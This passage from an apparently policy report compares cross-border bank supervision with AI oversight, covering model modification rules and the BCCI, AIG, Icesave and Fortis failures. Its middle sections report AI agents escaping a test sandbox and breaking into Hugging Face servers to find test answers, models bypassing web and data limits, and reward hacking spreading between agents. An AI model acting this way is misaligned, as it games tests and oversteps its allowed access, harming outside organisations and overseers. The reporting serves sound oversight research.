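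### Binding mediation

When banking authorities in the EU disagree, one of them can ask the EBA for help. The EBA first tries to bring about an agreement. If that fails, it can issue a decision that both must follow. The EBA (2018) announced the first such case in June of that year. The National Bank of Romania and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that plans for the failure of large banks in the euro area, disagreed about the plans for two banking groups. Without siding with either, the EBA told both authorities to study whether the obstacles they had identified were serious, and to consider other plans if the preferred one proved unworkable.

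Authorities rarely use the procedure. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)661* (2017), which reproduces part of a European Commission review, reports nine requests for mediation since the EBA's creation, three of them for binding mediation, and all nine had ended in agreement. The EBA's *Mediation* page lists only one binding decision besides the Romanian case, on a 2023 dispute between the Spanish and Belgian deposit guarantee funds. Neither dispute was between two bank supervisors.

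In its review, the Commission took the early settlements as a sign that mediation encourages authorities to agree. Supervisors may instead be avoiding formal disputes with colleagues they will need to work with later. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

The first difficulty for an AI college would be time. In disputes about plans for failing banks, authorities have four months to reach an agreement, and the EBA then has one month to decide. That is far too long for dealing with an escaped agent or an imminent release, though it would be acceptable for a recurring disagreement, such as whether the developer must test every major model on applicants with short credit histories.

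Exceptions could be a bigger problem. Under the rules the EU Monitor text describes, an authority could block a binding decision on a failure plan by judging that the dispute might affect its country's public finances. Governments would probably demand a similar national security exception for AI, and the US government could invoke it for almost any frontier model.

Binding mediation also depends on a shared legal system. The Basel Committee thought joint decisions on capital and liquidity were probably unrealistic for countries without a common legal or regulatory framework. The EU could use binding mediation internally, for example when the AI Office refuses an Irish request to investigate a lending tool. The mediator would have to be independent of the Commission, since the AI Office is part of it. No existing body could impose a decision on both the EU and the United States, so each would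 have to rely on negotiation and its power over its own market.

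## Where a model's behaviour is set and who can correct it

A supervisory college can pool what its members know about a fault, but a company has to fix it, and which company can do so depends on where the fault came from. The more a product's behaviour depends on the model rather than on the instructions, tools and staff around it, the stronger the case for a central supervisor over sector regulators. Incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both forms of oversight.

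### Six stages at which behaviour can change

For each stage, the table gives a fault that could make the Irish bank's lending assistant refuse too many recent arrivals.

| Stage | Possible fault | Who can observe it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learned to treat a short credit history as a sign of default | The developer, if it tests for this; others only through the model's answers | The developer |
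| Fine-tuning | The Polish firm's loan files contain few recent arrivals | The Polish firm, and the developer if the fine-tuning runs on its servers | The Polish firm |
| Instructions | A line in the bank's policy warns against short credit histories | Each company, for the instructions it wrote | The company that wrote the line |
| Tools | The credit register has no foreign records, and the assistant reads the blank as a bad sign | The Polish firm, and the bank from its files | The Polish firm |
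| Other agents | One agent checks identity and another checks income, but none checks the final decision | A company that can read all the agents' messages | The company that assigns the agents' tasks |
| Staff use | Loan officers confirm every refusal without reading the file | The bank and its financial supervisor | The bank |

Training faults are the hardest to correct, because a change to the model affects every product built on it. The Polish firm might prefer to add an instruction that compensates for the fault. Fine-tuning can also accidentally undo the developer's work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened models' safeguards. The Polish firm might not notice, because it would test its assistant on loan applications, not on requests for help with fraud.

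Faults from different stages can also combine. Suppose the bank runs the same 1,000 applications from recent arrivals through the assistant four times. With the old model, the assistant refuses 200 applicants without the line about short credit histories and 210 with it. With the new one, it refuses 205 without the line and 290 with it. The update alone adds five refusals and the line alone adds ten, but together they add 90, so the increase cannot be divided into a percentage due to the model and a percentage due to the line.

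Either company could remove most of the extra refusals, the bank by deleting the line or the developer by restoring the old version. Deleting the line is quicker and affects only one bank, but other banks may have written something similar, so the developer should know about the problem. The test depends on having the old version, which the developer may have withdrawn. An authority with power over the developer could require it to keep the previous version available for a few months after each update.

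### Rules for companies that modify a model

Williams and colleagues examine what the EU and the UK could do about the thousands of companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify somebody else's model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reportedly had over 900,000 models on its site by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Just over 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did late that year.

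A government could regulate these companies directly by making them register, test the modified model, replace any safeguards they had weakened and report incidents. An authority could then act against the company that caused a problem without going through the developer. But it would have many companies to watch, and the cost of compliance would fall hardest on start-ups, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. A company that can access the model only through the developer's servers may also be unable to find out how its changes affected the model.

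Alternatively, the government could put the duty on the developer. The developer would have to test how modifications might make its model more dangerous, vet its customers and cut off those that removed safeguards. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, and many developers say they already do some of these things. But the authority would have no direct power over a company that made a dangerous change. A cautious developer might ban useful modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring them. Many of these controls are also impractical once people can download the model.

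Rules that cover only the developer could even help it avoid its own duties. Suppose the law bars the American developer from training on certain data about dangerous pathogens but leaves modifiers alone. The developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the finished model on that data. Williams and colleagues mention, as a possible remedy, holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work. Consolidated supervision deals with banking groups in much the same way.

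The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing negligence law applies. Guidance needs no new legislation, and negligence law imposes liability only after harm occurs. But many small firms would probably not follow the guidance, and a rejected borrower would struggle to prove which company had been careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now. They also recommend that governments that regulate developers require them to plan for likely modifications. If modified models caused enough harm, governments might then impose direct duties on companies that modify an already regulated model, but only on those that knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable.

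This caution is reasonable, since Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". But the direct duties would probably not cover the Polish firm, which never meant to alter a safeguard and has no reason to expect a disaster. The rules on products would still cover unfair lending.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model as a provider, with a developer's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For models without systemic risk, these duties cover only the modification.

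Suppose the American developer trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. A firm modifying the model would then count as a model provider at 10²⁵ operations. According to Williams and colleagues, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. If the Polish firm used a full 1%, or 3 × 10²³ operations, it would need about 33 times as much to count as a model provider.

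The Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of that figure. The threshold would then fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still 11 times what the firm uses.

The rule is simple and spares thousands of small firms, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements that need little computing power, such as teaching a model to use a search engine or to reason step by step. Most of those studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have, and many more than a twentyfold increase would have. A new instruction can change a model's behaviour without any training. Yet a firm could use enough computing power to cross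 the threshold by teaching a small model Maltese, without making it any more dangerous.

Because the threshold is a share of the original model's training compute, it also allows larger changes to larger models before the modifier becomes a provider. A modification that takes 10²⁴ operations uses half the compute of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴, so the modifier becomes a provider. The same modification to the American model uses about 3% of the original compute, so the modifier does not.

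Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds a related weakness in the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Like the threshold in California's vetoed bill, it may miss models whose ability comes from computing for longer when they answer. Williams and colleagues would treat heavy computing as only one sign of risk, alongside a warning from the developer or a large improvement on dangerous tasks. This would catch more of the changes that matter but leave each modifier to judge its own risk.

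Even if the Polish firm stays below the one-third threshold, its assistant will have to meet the requirements for high-risk products. The threshold matters more for modified models in products that the Act does not class as high-risk.

### Incidents with no customer involved

The best evidence for overseeing developers comes from their own laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents being tested escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

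OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. Its review of the prototype's training found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased over time. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour.

The test also contributed, because agents that could not solve a task honestly were more likely to look for another way. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from that group.

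A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company took an internal server offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July. The company detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

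However, in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to break into systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the standing instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. Even a tendency that developed in training therefore depended heavily on the set-up around the model. OpenAI controlled both the model and the set-up in this case, but downstream providers often write their own instructions. A model supervisor that tested only OpenAI's commercial set-up could underestimate the risk in other companies' products.

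Anthropic described four incidents of its own in September 2026. All happened during security tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In the most serious, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. A supervisor should therefore examine the developer's contractors as well.

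The incidents also give reason to doubt pre-release tests. Anthropic's own checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. When the company later recreated part of the worst incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Past incidents were also hard to find. The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents, and the second covered about 481 million. A public authority could hardly run such a search without the developer's tools and staff.

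The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, found similar behaviour in the same model. When the institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This shows that an outside authority with good access can detect such faults. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its tests at the time, and the model's actions affected real people and organisations. An authority that tests dangerous models needs to isolate its tests as carefully as a developer should.

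Anthropic reported milder cases the next month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In separate cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and evaded limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In its internal use, Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so no independent customer could have noticed a problem.

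### Faults that appear when agents work together

A product may divide its work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, giving both the same jobs and running every agent on the same model. One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal.

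The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which alone brings the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

Teams of agents sacrificed patients' interests more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer that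 tested its model only as a single agent, or only in one kind of team, could not have predicted these results.

Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software or to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis job, though they explained the news results less well. Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

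A downstream provider could make that change without altering the model. The study covers only Anthropic's models and jobs with deliberately incompatible goals, but many lenders also have to choose between profit and fair treatment. An earlier study, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, one of which concerned profits from loans. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026) reports that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

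Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade workarounds and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated to pass the test when working alone, and 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted.

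The instructions had a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that were not told this and had no earlier work to copy, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of the cheats it assessed, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one of these cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

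The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the results suggest that the developer could reduce the problem by training a model that resists bad examples, and that the downstream provider could reduce it by removing a harmful sentence or checking work properly before accepting it.

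### Faults that fall between the authorities

A model supervisor with access to the developer could find a dangerous tendency that grew during training, a poorly isolated test or an ignored alert. National authorities that examine the lending assistant could find unsuitable loan files or a badly designed tool. A financial supervisor could find unfair refusals and careless human review. Each could still miss a fault that depends on something it does not examine.

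In the example with 1,000 applications, a model supervisor would test the new version without the bank's policy and find five more refusals. The bank had tested its policy on the old version and found ten more. Neither result would cause much concern. Only a test of the complete assistant after the update would reveal all 90. The financial supervisor could require the bank to run that test, but the bank would first need to know that the model had changed.

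Teams of agents from different companies would be harder to check. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent, although a product's main agent may pass tasks to agents that other companies built. Suppose the Polish firm's agent uses a Dutch company's agent to check identity and an Indian company's agent to estimate income. Each agent might pass its own tests, but perhaps no company would have all the messages between them. The law could make the Polish firm keep those messages and answer for the whole product. But if another company's agent were faulty, the Polish firm could only stop using it, not correct it.

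A modified model can also go untested if the product that uses it is not high-risk. A firm might fine-tune the American model into a general office assistant and accidentally weaken its refusal to help with fraud. The change would be far too small to meet the one-third test, so the firm would not have a developer's duties. The AI Office could question the American developer, but the original model would still refuse such requests. No authority would have a routine reason to test the modified version.

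Models still in testing are another gap in oversight, and the dispute over the AI Act's research exclusion may leave it open in the EU. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. On introducing it, its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report serious events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the reporting requirement does not cover it.

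Without such reports, an authority may know about the harm but not which model caused it. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A model supervisor that had received OpenAI's alerts from 27 June and 5 July could have contacted the company that day.

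## What four bank failures show about divided responsibility

Before several international banks failed, different organisations each held part of the evidence, as with the Hugging Face break-in. Inquiries and courts later worked out what each supervisor had known. At BCCI, no supervisor accepted responsibility for the whole bank. AIG had a group supervisor that misjudged the group. British and Dutch savers with Icesave depended on a supervisor in Iceland. The supervisors of Fortis cooperated until their governments had to find money over a weekend.

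Four failures can't show how often divided oversight works, because few people investigate banks that survive. Each failure also has another possible explanation, such as fraud, weak staff or missing money, so the bank might have failed no matter how governments had arranged its supervision.

### BCCI: a bank that no supervisor wanted

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, set up the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in Luxembourg in 1972. According to the House of Lords in *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), the group added a Luxembourg holding company in 1974 and a second bank, in the Cayman Islands, in 1975. One firm audited the Luxembourg side and another audited the Cayman side until 1987, when Price Waterhouse began auditing the whole group. The group's senior managers worked in London.

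Luxembourg was formally BCCI's home supervisor, but about 98% of the group's business lay outside its jurisdiction. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate subcommittee's 1992 report, adds that the Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, treated BCCI as a foreign bank. A 1979 law let it rely on a foreign supervisor's assurances about a bank whose principal place of business was abroad. By June 1980 BCCI's principal place of business was in Britain, but the Bank of England kept relying on Luxembourg.

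In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI put its British business into a separate British company, so that the Bank of England could take the lead in supervising it. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. One of its directors, Brian Quinn, later explained to Parliament: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December its officials spent a week at BCCI's London offices. One reported that these were BCCI's real head office and that the Bank of England was in effect its main supervisor. He suggested offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its head office elsewhere.

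Luxembourg then pressed for a supervisory college, which it considered second best to consolidated supervision. The college first met in 1988, with supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland. They discussed BCCI's very large loans to a few borrowers, but nobody asked for a plan or timetable to reduce them. In spring 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were paying no interest, and that BCCI had released money without approval from its central credit committee. According to the Senate chapter, neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any specific action in response.

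In January 1990, two BCCI companies pleaded guilty in Florida to money laundering, and the Bank of England let BCCI keep its British authorisation. In April, Price Waterhouse reported that some transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England did not think this proved fraud on a scale that justified closure. It backed a rescue by the government of Abu Dhabi, and BCCI moved its head office and records there. The Senate chapter found that the Bank of England also withheld information the US Federal Reserve had requested about BCCI's loans against shares in an American bank. That delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

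In June 1990 Luxembourg admitted that it could no longer supervise BCCI and gave the group 12 to 15 months to leave. The Cayman supervisor said that BCCI's bank there would have to leave too. So all three authorities knew that the bank was in serious trouble, and each was trying to pass it to somebody else. Price Waterhouse delivered a full account of the fraud in June 1991, and on 5 July the Bank of England led an international operation to close the bank.

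In a statement to Parliament, the British government blamed the losses squarely on the criminals who had planned the fraud (Hansard, 1992). Lord Justice Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, thought that Price Waterhouse and the main shareholders should have told the Bank of England more, and sooner. He found no bad faith or cover-up by the Bank of England, but according to the Senate chapter, it inadvertently became a partner to a cover-up. In 2001 the House of Lords allowed BCCI's liquidators to take the Bank of England to trial for deliberate or reckless misconduct. The liquidators abandoned the claim in November 2005, and the judge completely exonerated the Bank of England and its staff, according to the Bank of England (2006).

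Fraud explains why the accounts were false, but not why the college did so little with the warnings it received in 1989, or why Britain left the lead role with a supervisor that had asked to give it up. Bingham concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long. He thought the most important lesson was to outlaw group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing how a bank does business.

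### The minimum standards of 1992

The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), which uses the older spelling of Basel, turned parts of the Concordat into four standards that members expected one another to observe:

1. A home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision oversees every international bank. It receives reliable figures on the bank's worldwide business, and it can forbid company structures that obstruct supervision and stop the bank from opening in particular countries.
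2. A bank needs the consent of both its home supervisor and the host supervisor before it opens a foreign office.
3. The home supervisor has the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. A host supervisor that finds any of these standards unmet can restrict the bank or refuse to let it in.

Hosts enforce the other standards mainly through the fourth. If the home supervisor is unable or unwilling to improve, the host should keep the bank out. It may instead admit the bank on conditions, but it must then supervise the local business fully itself. A host that followed this rule could not, as the Bank of England had, let a bank grow on its territory while relying on a supervisor that could not see most of the group.

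Another provision deals with banks whose managers work far from the legal head office. If the usual division of duties doesn't suit a bank, either supervisor must start talks about who should take the lead. A supervisor that does nothing accepts the usual division and can't later claim that it never agreed to its duties.

The standards did less about supervisors who keep information from one another. The Committee decided that information-sharing still had to be handled case by case and could not yet be usefully reduced to a minimum standard. It asked supervisors only to commit to cooperating as well as possible, particularly on documented allegations of fraud. This was a serious omission, given what the Federal Reserve had not been told about BCCI. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the new rules did not significantly improve regulation and left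 gaps that still allowed banks to escape it. Four years later supervisors were still having trouble applying the standards, and the Basle Committee (1996) published 29 recommendations for removing the obstacles, drawn up by a working group that included offshore supervisors.

The United States had already written the right to refuse into law in 1991. The act barred new foreign banks that had no consolidated supervision at home and let the Federal Reserve examine any foreign bank's American offices. According to the Senate chapter, the act would still admit a bank from a country with lax supervision. The effectiveness of a right to refuse therefore depends on how well the host country judges the home supervisor.

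### AIG: a group supervisor that looked at the wrong company

Unlike BCCI, American International Group (AIG) had a real group supervisor. In 2008 AIG was one of the world's largest insurers. It owned more than 70 American insurance companies, which state regulators supervised, and many more abroad. It also owned a small savings bank and AIG Financial Products, a trading unit with offices in Connecticut and London.

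AIG's savings bank made up well under 1% of the group, but it determined who supervised the parent company. Under American law, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that mostly dealt with mortgage lenders, supervised the owners of savings banks. European authorities accepted the OTS as AIG's consolidated supervisor, so they did not set up group supervision of their own.

AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a debt security defaults. By 2007 it had insured about $79 billion of complex securities, many backed by American mortgages. The contracts could also require AIG to hand over cash if the securities' market price fell or a rating agency downgraded AIG, even long before any default. Some banks that had bought the swaps began demanding cash in the summer of 2007.

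These banks understood the danger better than the supervisor did. John Reich, a former director of the OTS, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the swaps. Another senior official told the Commission that the agency's power over the parent company was meant to protect the savings bank. On that view, the trading unit mattered only if it threatened the savings bank, although the OTS had presented itself in Europe as supervisor of the whole group. In March 2008 its examiners criticised AIG's control of the unit, but the company had stopped selling most of these swaps more than two years earlier and could not easily get out of the ones it had already sold.

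On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which left it owing billions of dollars more in cash. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment reached about $182 billion, which AIG later repaid.

One can blame the OTS's staff rather than the division of responsibility. The agency had legal authority over the parent and could ask about any part of the group. Its acting director told Congress in 2009 that, in hindsight, it should have made AIG stop selling the swaps sooner. State regulators did not do much better. The AIG insurers they supervised lent out securities and invested the cash they received in mortgage debt, which cost AIG more than $20 billion. So more sector regulation would not obviously have saved AIG.

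But the weak staffing followed partly from the law. Congress had tied the choice of group supervisor to the ownership of a savings bank, so an agency with experts in home loans became responsible for a derivatives business. The agency was also funded by fees from the companies it supervised, which gave it a reason to keep large ones content. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and moved its work on parent companies to the Federal Reserve. On paper, AIG had met the first of the Basel standards, which calls for a supervisor that "capably performs" consolidated supervision, but nobody had checked carefully enough whether the OTS was capable.

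### Icesave: foreign savers and a home supervisor

In October 2006, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki began offering internet savings accounts in Britain under the name Icesave. It ran the accounts through its London branch rather than the British subsidiary it already owned. *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), from the Icelandic parliament's Special Investigation Commission, explains that British rules would have limited how much money a subsidiary could pass to the rest of the group, while a branch could send it to Iceland. Landsbanki opened a similar branch service in Amsterdam in May 2008.

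Because Landsbanki chose to operate in Britain through a branch, Iceland's financial supervisor was responsible for the bank's soundness, and Iceland's guarantee fund was responsible for the first €20,000 or so of each saver's money. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), as the host supervisor, would normally have supervised the branch's liquidity. But it had granted Landsbanki a concession that left liquidity to the parent bank and the Icelandic supervisor until 2011.

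By mid-2007 Landsbanki's London branch held £5.5 billion of deposits, including large sums from companies and institutions. Iceland's central bank had £1.2 billion in foreign currency reserves, so it could not have lent Landsbanki nearly enough if depositors had rushed to withdraw pounds. The Commission thought the central bank should have seen this at the time, but found no sign that any Icelandic authority had assessed the risk. The central bank had stopped collecting detailed figures on deposits by branch, which one of its governors later called a bad mistake.

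The authorities knew much more by early 2008. Iceland's central bank warned three ministers in February, and its governors discussed the deposits with the governor of the Bank of England in March. At a meeting that month, according to the central bank's draft minutes, Landsbanki's chief executive called Icesave and the large institutional deposits "two time-bombs". Moving Icesave to a subsidiary would have taken about six months, and the FSA wanted Landsbanki to move substantial assets with it. The Commission found no document showing that Icelandic authorities formally asked for the move at that time or demanded a schedule.

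On Sunday 5 October the FSA told Landsbanki that its London branch was out of money and needed £200 million by the next morning. Savers had withdrawn £318 million over the weekend. Iceland's central bank refused to help, the branch closed on Monday evening and Landsbanki collapsed on Tuesday. The Icelandic supervisor moved domestic deposits to a new state-owned bank but left the British and Dutch deposits behind. Britain paid its retail savers in full, and the Netherlands paid up to €100,000 per depositor.

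Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, first ran a similar British service through a branch but soon moved it to a British subsidiary because newspapers were questioning the Icelandic guarantee. Hoban (2012), a British Treasury minister, told Parliament that on 8 October 2008 the FSA found the subsidiary in breach of its licence conditions and decided to bar it from taking new deposits. Local supervision did not save the subsidiary, but it gave Britain authority over the company and made the British guarantee scheme, rather than Iceland's, responsible for its savers from the start.

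The authority that enforces European Economic Area law in Iceland took the Icelandic government to court over Icesave. It argued that an EU directive obliged the government to ensure that savers received the minimum €20,000 if the guarantee fund could not pay. Iceland replied that it only had to set up a proper fund, and that no fund could have survived the failure of nearly all the country's banks. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) records that Icelandic law required the fund's assets to equal just 1% of guaranteed deposits.

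The court ruled for Iceland. According to the summary in the EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013), the directive did not require a state to guarantee payment in a crisis of that size. The directive let savers sue the fund but gave them no claim against the government. The court also rejected the discrimination claims on narrow grounds. Iceland had moved the domestic deposits before the declaration that triggered the directive, and the enforcement authority had limited its case to the minimum payment. The court therefore did not decide whether a government may rescue all its own savers' deposits and leave foreigners with less.

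A shortage of foreign currency is a strong rival explanation here. Banks with 93% of Iceland's commercial banking business had failed by March 2009, and a better agreement between supervisors would not have created foreign currency. But a subsidiary with its own assets in London would have limited how much British savers' money Landsbanki could use elsewhere, and supervisors had several months to insist on one. The legal structure helped determine who paid for Iceland's crash, although it did not cause the crash.

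A 2014 EU directive requires guarantee funds to build up more money in advance. It also requires the host country's fund to pay savers at a foreign bank's branch on behalf of the home country's fund. Britain's bank supervisor later limited the retail deposits a foreign bank can hold in a branch before it is expected to open a subsidiary. The 2014 directive did not overturn the court's ruling on the earlier law, as the commentary site Brussels Report points out.

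### Fortis: cooperation until the bill arrived

Fortis was a banking and insurance group with a Belgian and a Dutch parent company. Its main bank, in Brussels, owned large subsidiaries in the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Belgian supervisor led oversight of the banking group, and the Dutch central bank supervised the Dutch subsidiary. The two authorities had worked together for years and exchanged information regularly. On paper, this arrangement was close to what advocates of a lead supervisor with a college of supervisors want.

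In October 2007 Fortis joined two other banks in buying ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, and agreed to pay €24 billion for its share. Fortis then struggled to raise the money as markets worsened. By late September 2008 other banks no longer wanted to lend to Fortis, and customers were withdrawing their deposits.

Both supervisors knew this, but a 2010 Basel Committee report on the failure of cross-border banks found that the Belgian and Dutch authorities had assessed the available information differently and had not felt the same urgency. Belgium stood to suffer most if the main bank ran out of cash. The Netherlands had to protect the Dutch subsidiary and the newly acquired parts of ABN AMRO.

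On Sunday 28 September the three governments announced a joint rescue of €11.2 billion, though each would buy a stake in the bank on its own territory. Belgium was to put in €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion. The withdrawals continued, and on Friday 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch banking and insurance businesses outright for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest of the main bank and arranged to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

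The group had been broken up in five days. In December a Brussels appeal court suspended parts of the break-up because shareholders had not voted on it. They rejected the deal in February 2009 and approved a revised version in April. So the supervisors' cooperation had included neither a plan for sharing costs nor a legally secure way to divide the company.

Fortis's failure can also be blamed on its paying too much for ABN AMRO just before a financial crisis, a purchase that no supervisory arrangement could have made affordable. The break-up protected depositors, who lost nothing. On this view the national governments did their job, since only they had taxpayers' money to spend and voters to answer to. If they had planned the break-up, it would be hard to call it a failure of supervision. But they improvised it over two weekends, and despite their long cooperation they had not agreed in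 advance who would pay for what. The EU has since made supervisory colleges compulsory, required plans for the failure of cross-border banks and moved the largest euro-area banks under common authorities.

### Small host countries and ring-fencing

Belgium and the Netherlands were each important enough to Fortis to have their concerns heard, but many host countries matter much less to the banks that operate in them. In 2017 the Italian group UniCredit held 24% of the banking market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, so its failure could have left about a quarter of that market in trouble. Yet the business there was only 0.4% of the group. If the group's lead supervisor had 50 people and divided their time by the size of each business, one person would work on Bosnia and Herzegovina for one day a week.

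This can happen even when the lead supervisor is careful. A loss that wiped out the Bosnian business would hardly show in the group's accounts, so a supervisor concerned with the group's survival has good reason to focus on other parts of the group. The host supervisor can't rely on a seat in the supervisory college to change that, but it can ring-fence the local business in case the parent gets into difficulty.

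This protection can require a banking group to hold more spare capital. Suppose a group owns banks in five countries, and each could lose €100 million in a bad year, but no more than two are likely to do so in the same year. If the group can move money freely, €200 million of spare capital covers the likely losses. If all five host countries ring-fence, it needs €500 million. The group may respond by lending less, which could hurt a small country that depends on foreign banks more than a large one. If only one host ring-fences, that country is safer, but the other four have less capital to share.

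Ring-fencing also affects who gets paid after a failure. The BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) used BCCI to compare liquidation under the laws of Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. American authorities could use a foreign bank's local assets to pay the creditors of its local offices first. Suppose a failed bank owes €100 million and has €60 million, so every creditor would get 60% if all were treated equally. One host country holds €30 million of the assets but only €20 million of the debts. If it ring-fences those assets, local creditors are paid in full and the remaining €10 million goes abroad. The other creditors are owed €80 million but have only €40 million to share, so they get 50%.

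Each host gains by acting before the others, so hosts that distrust the home supervisor may seize assets early and bring down a bank that could have survived. Agreements can sometimes prevent this. In the Vienna Initiative of 2009, Western banks, including UniCredit, promised to keep supporting their subsidiaries in Bosnia and Herzegovina and several other countries. That gave hosts less reason to stop the banks from moving money out, but the arrangement depended on the banks' consent and on outside lenders such as the International Monetary Fund.

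### Foreign money and late intervention

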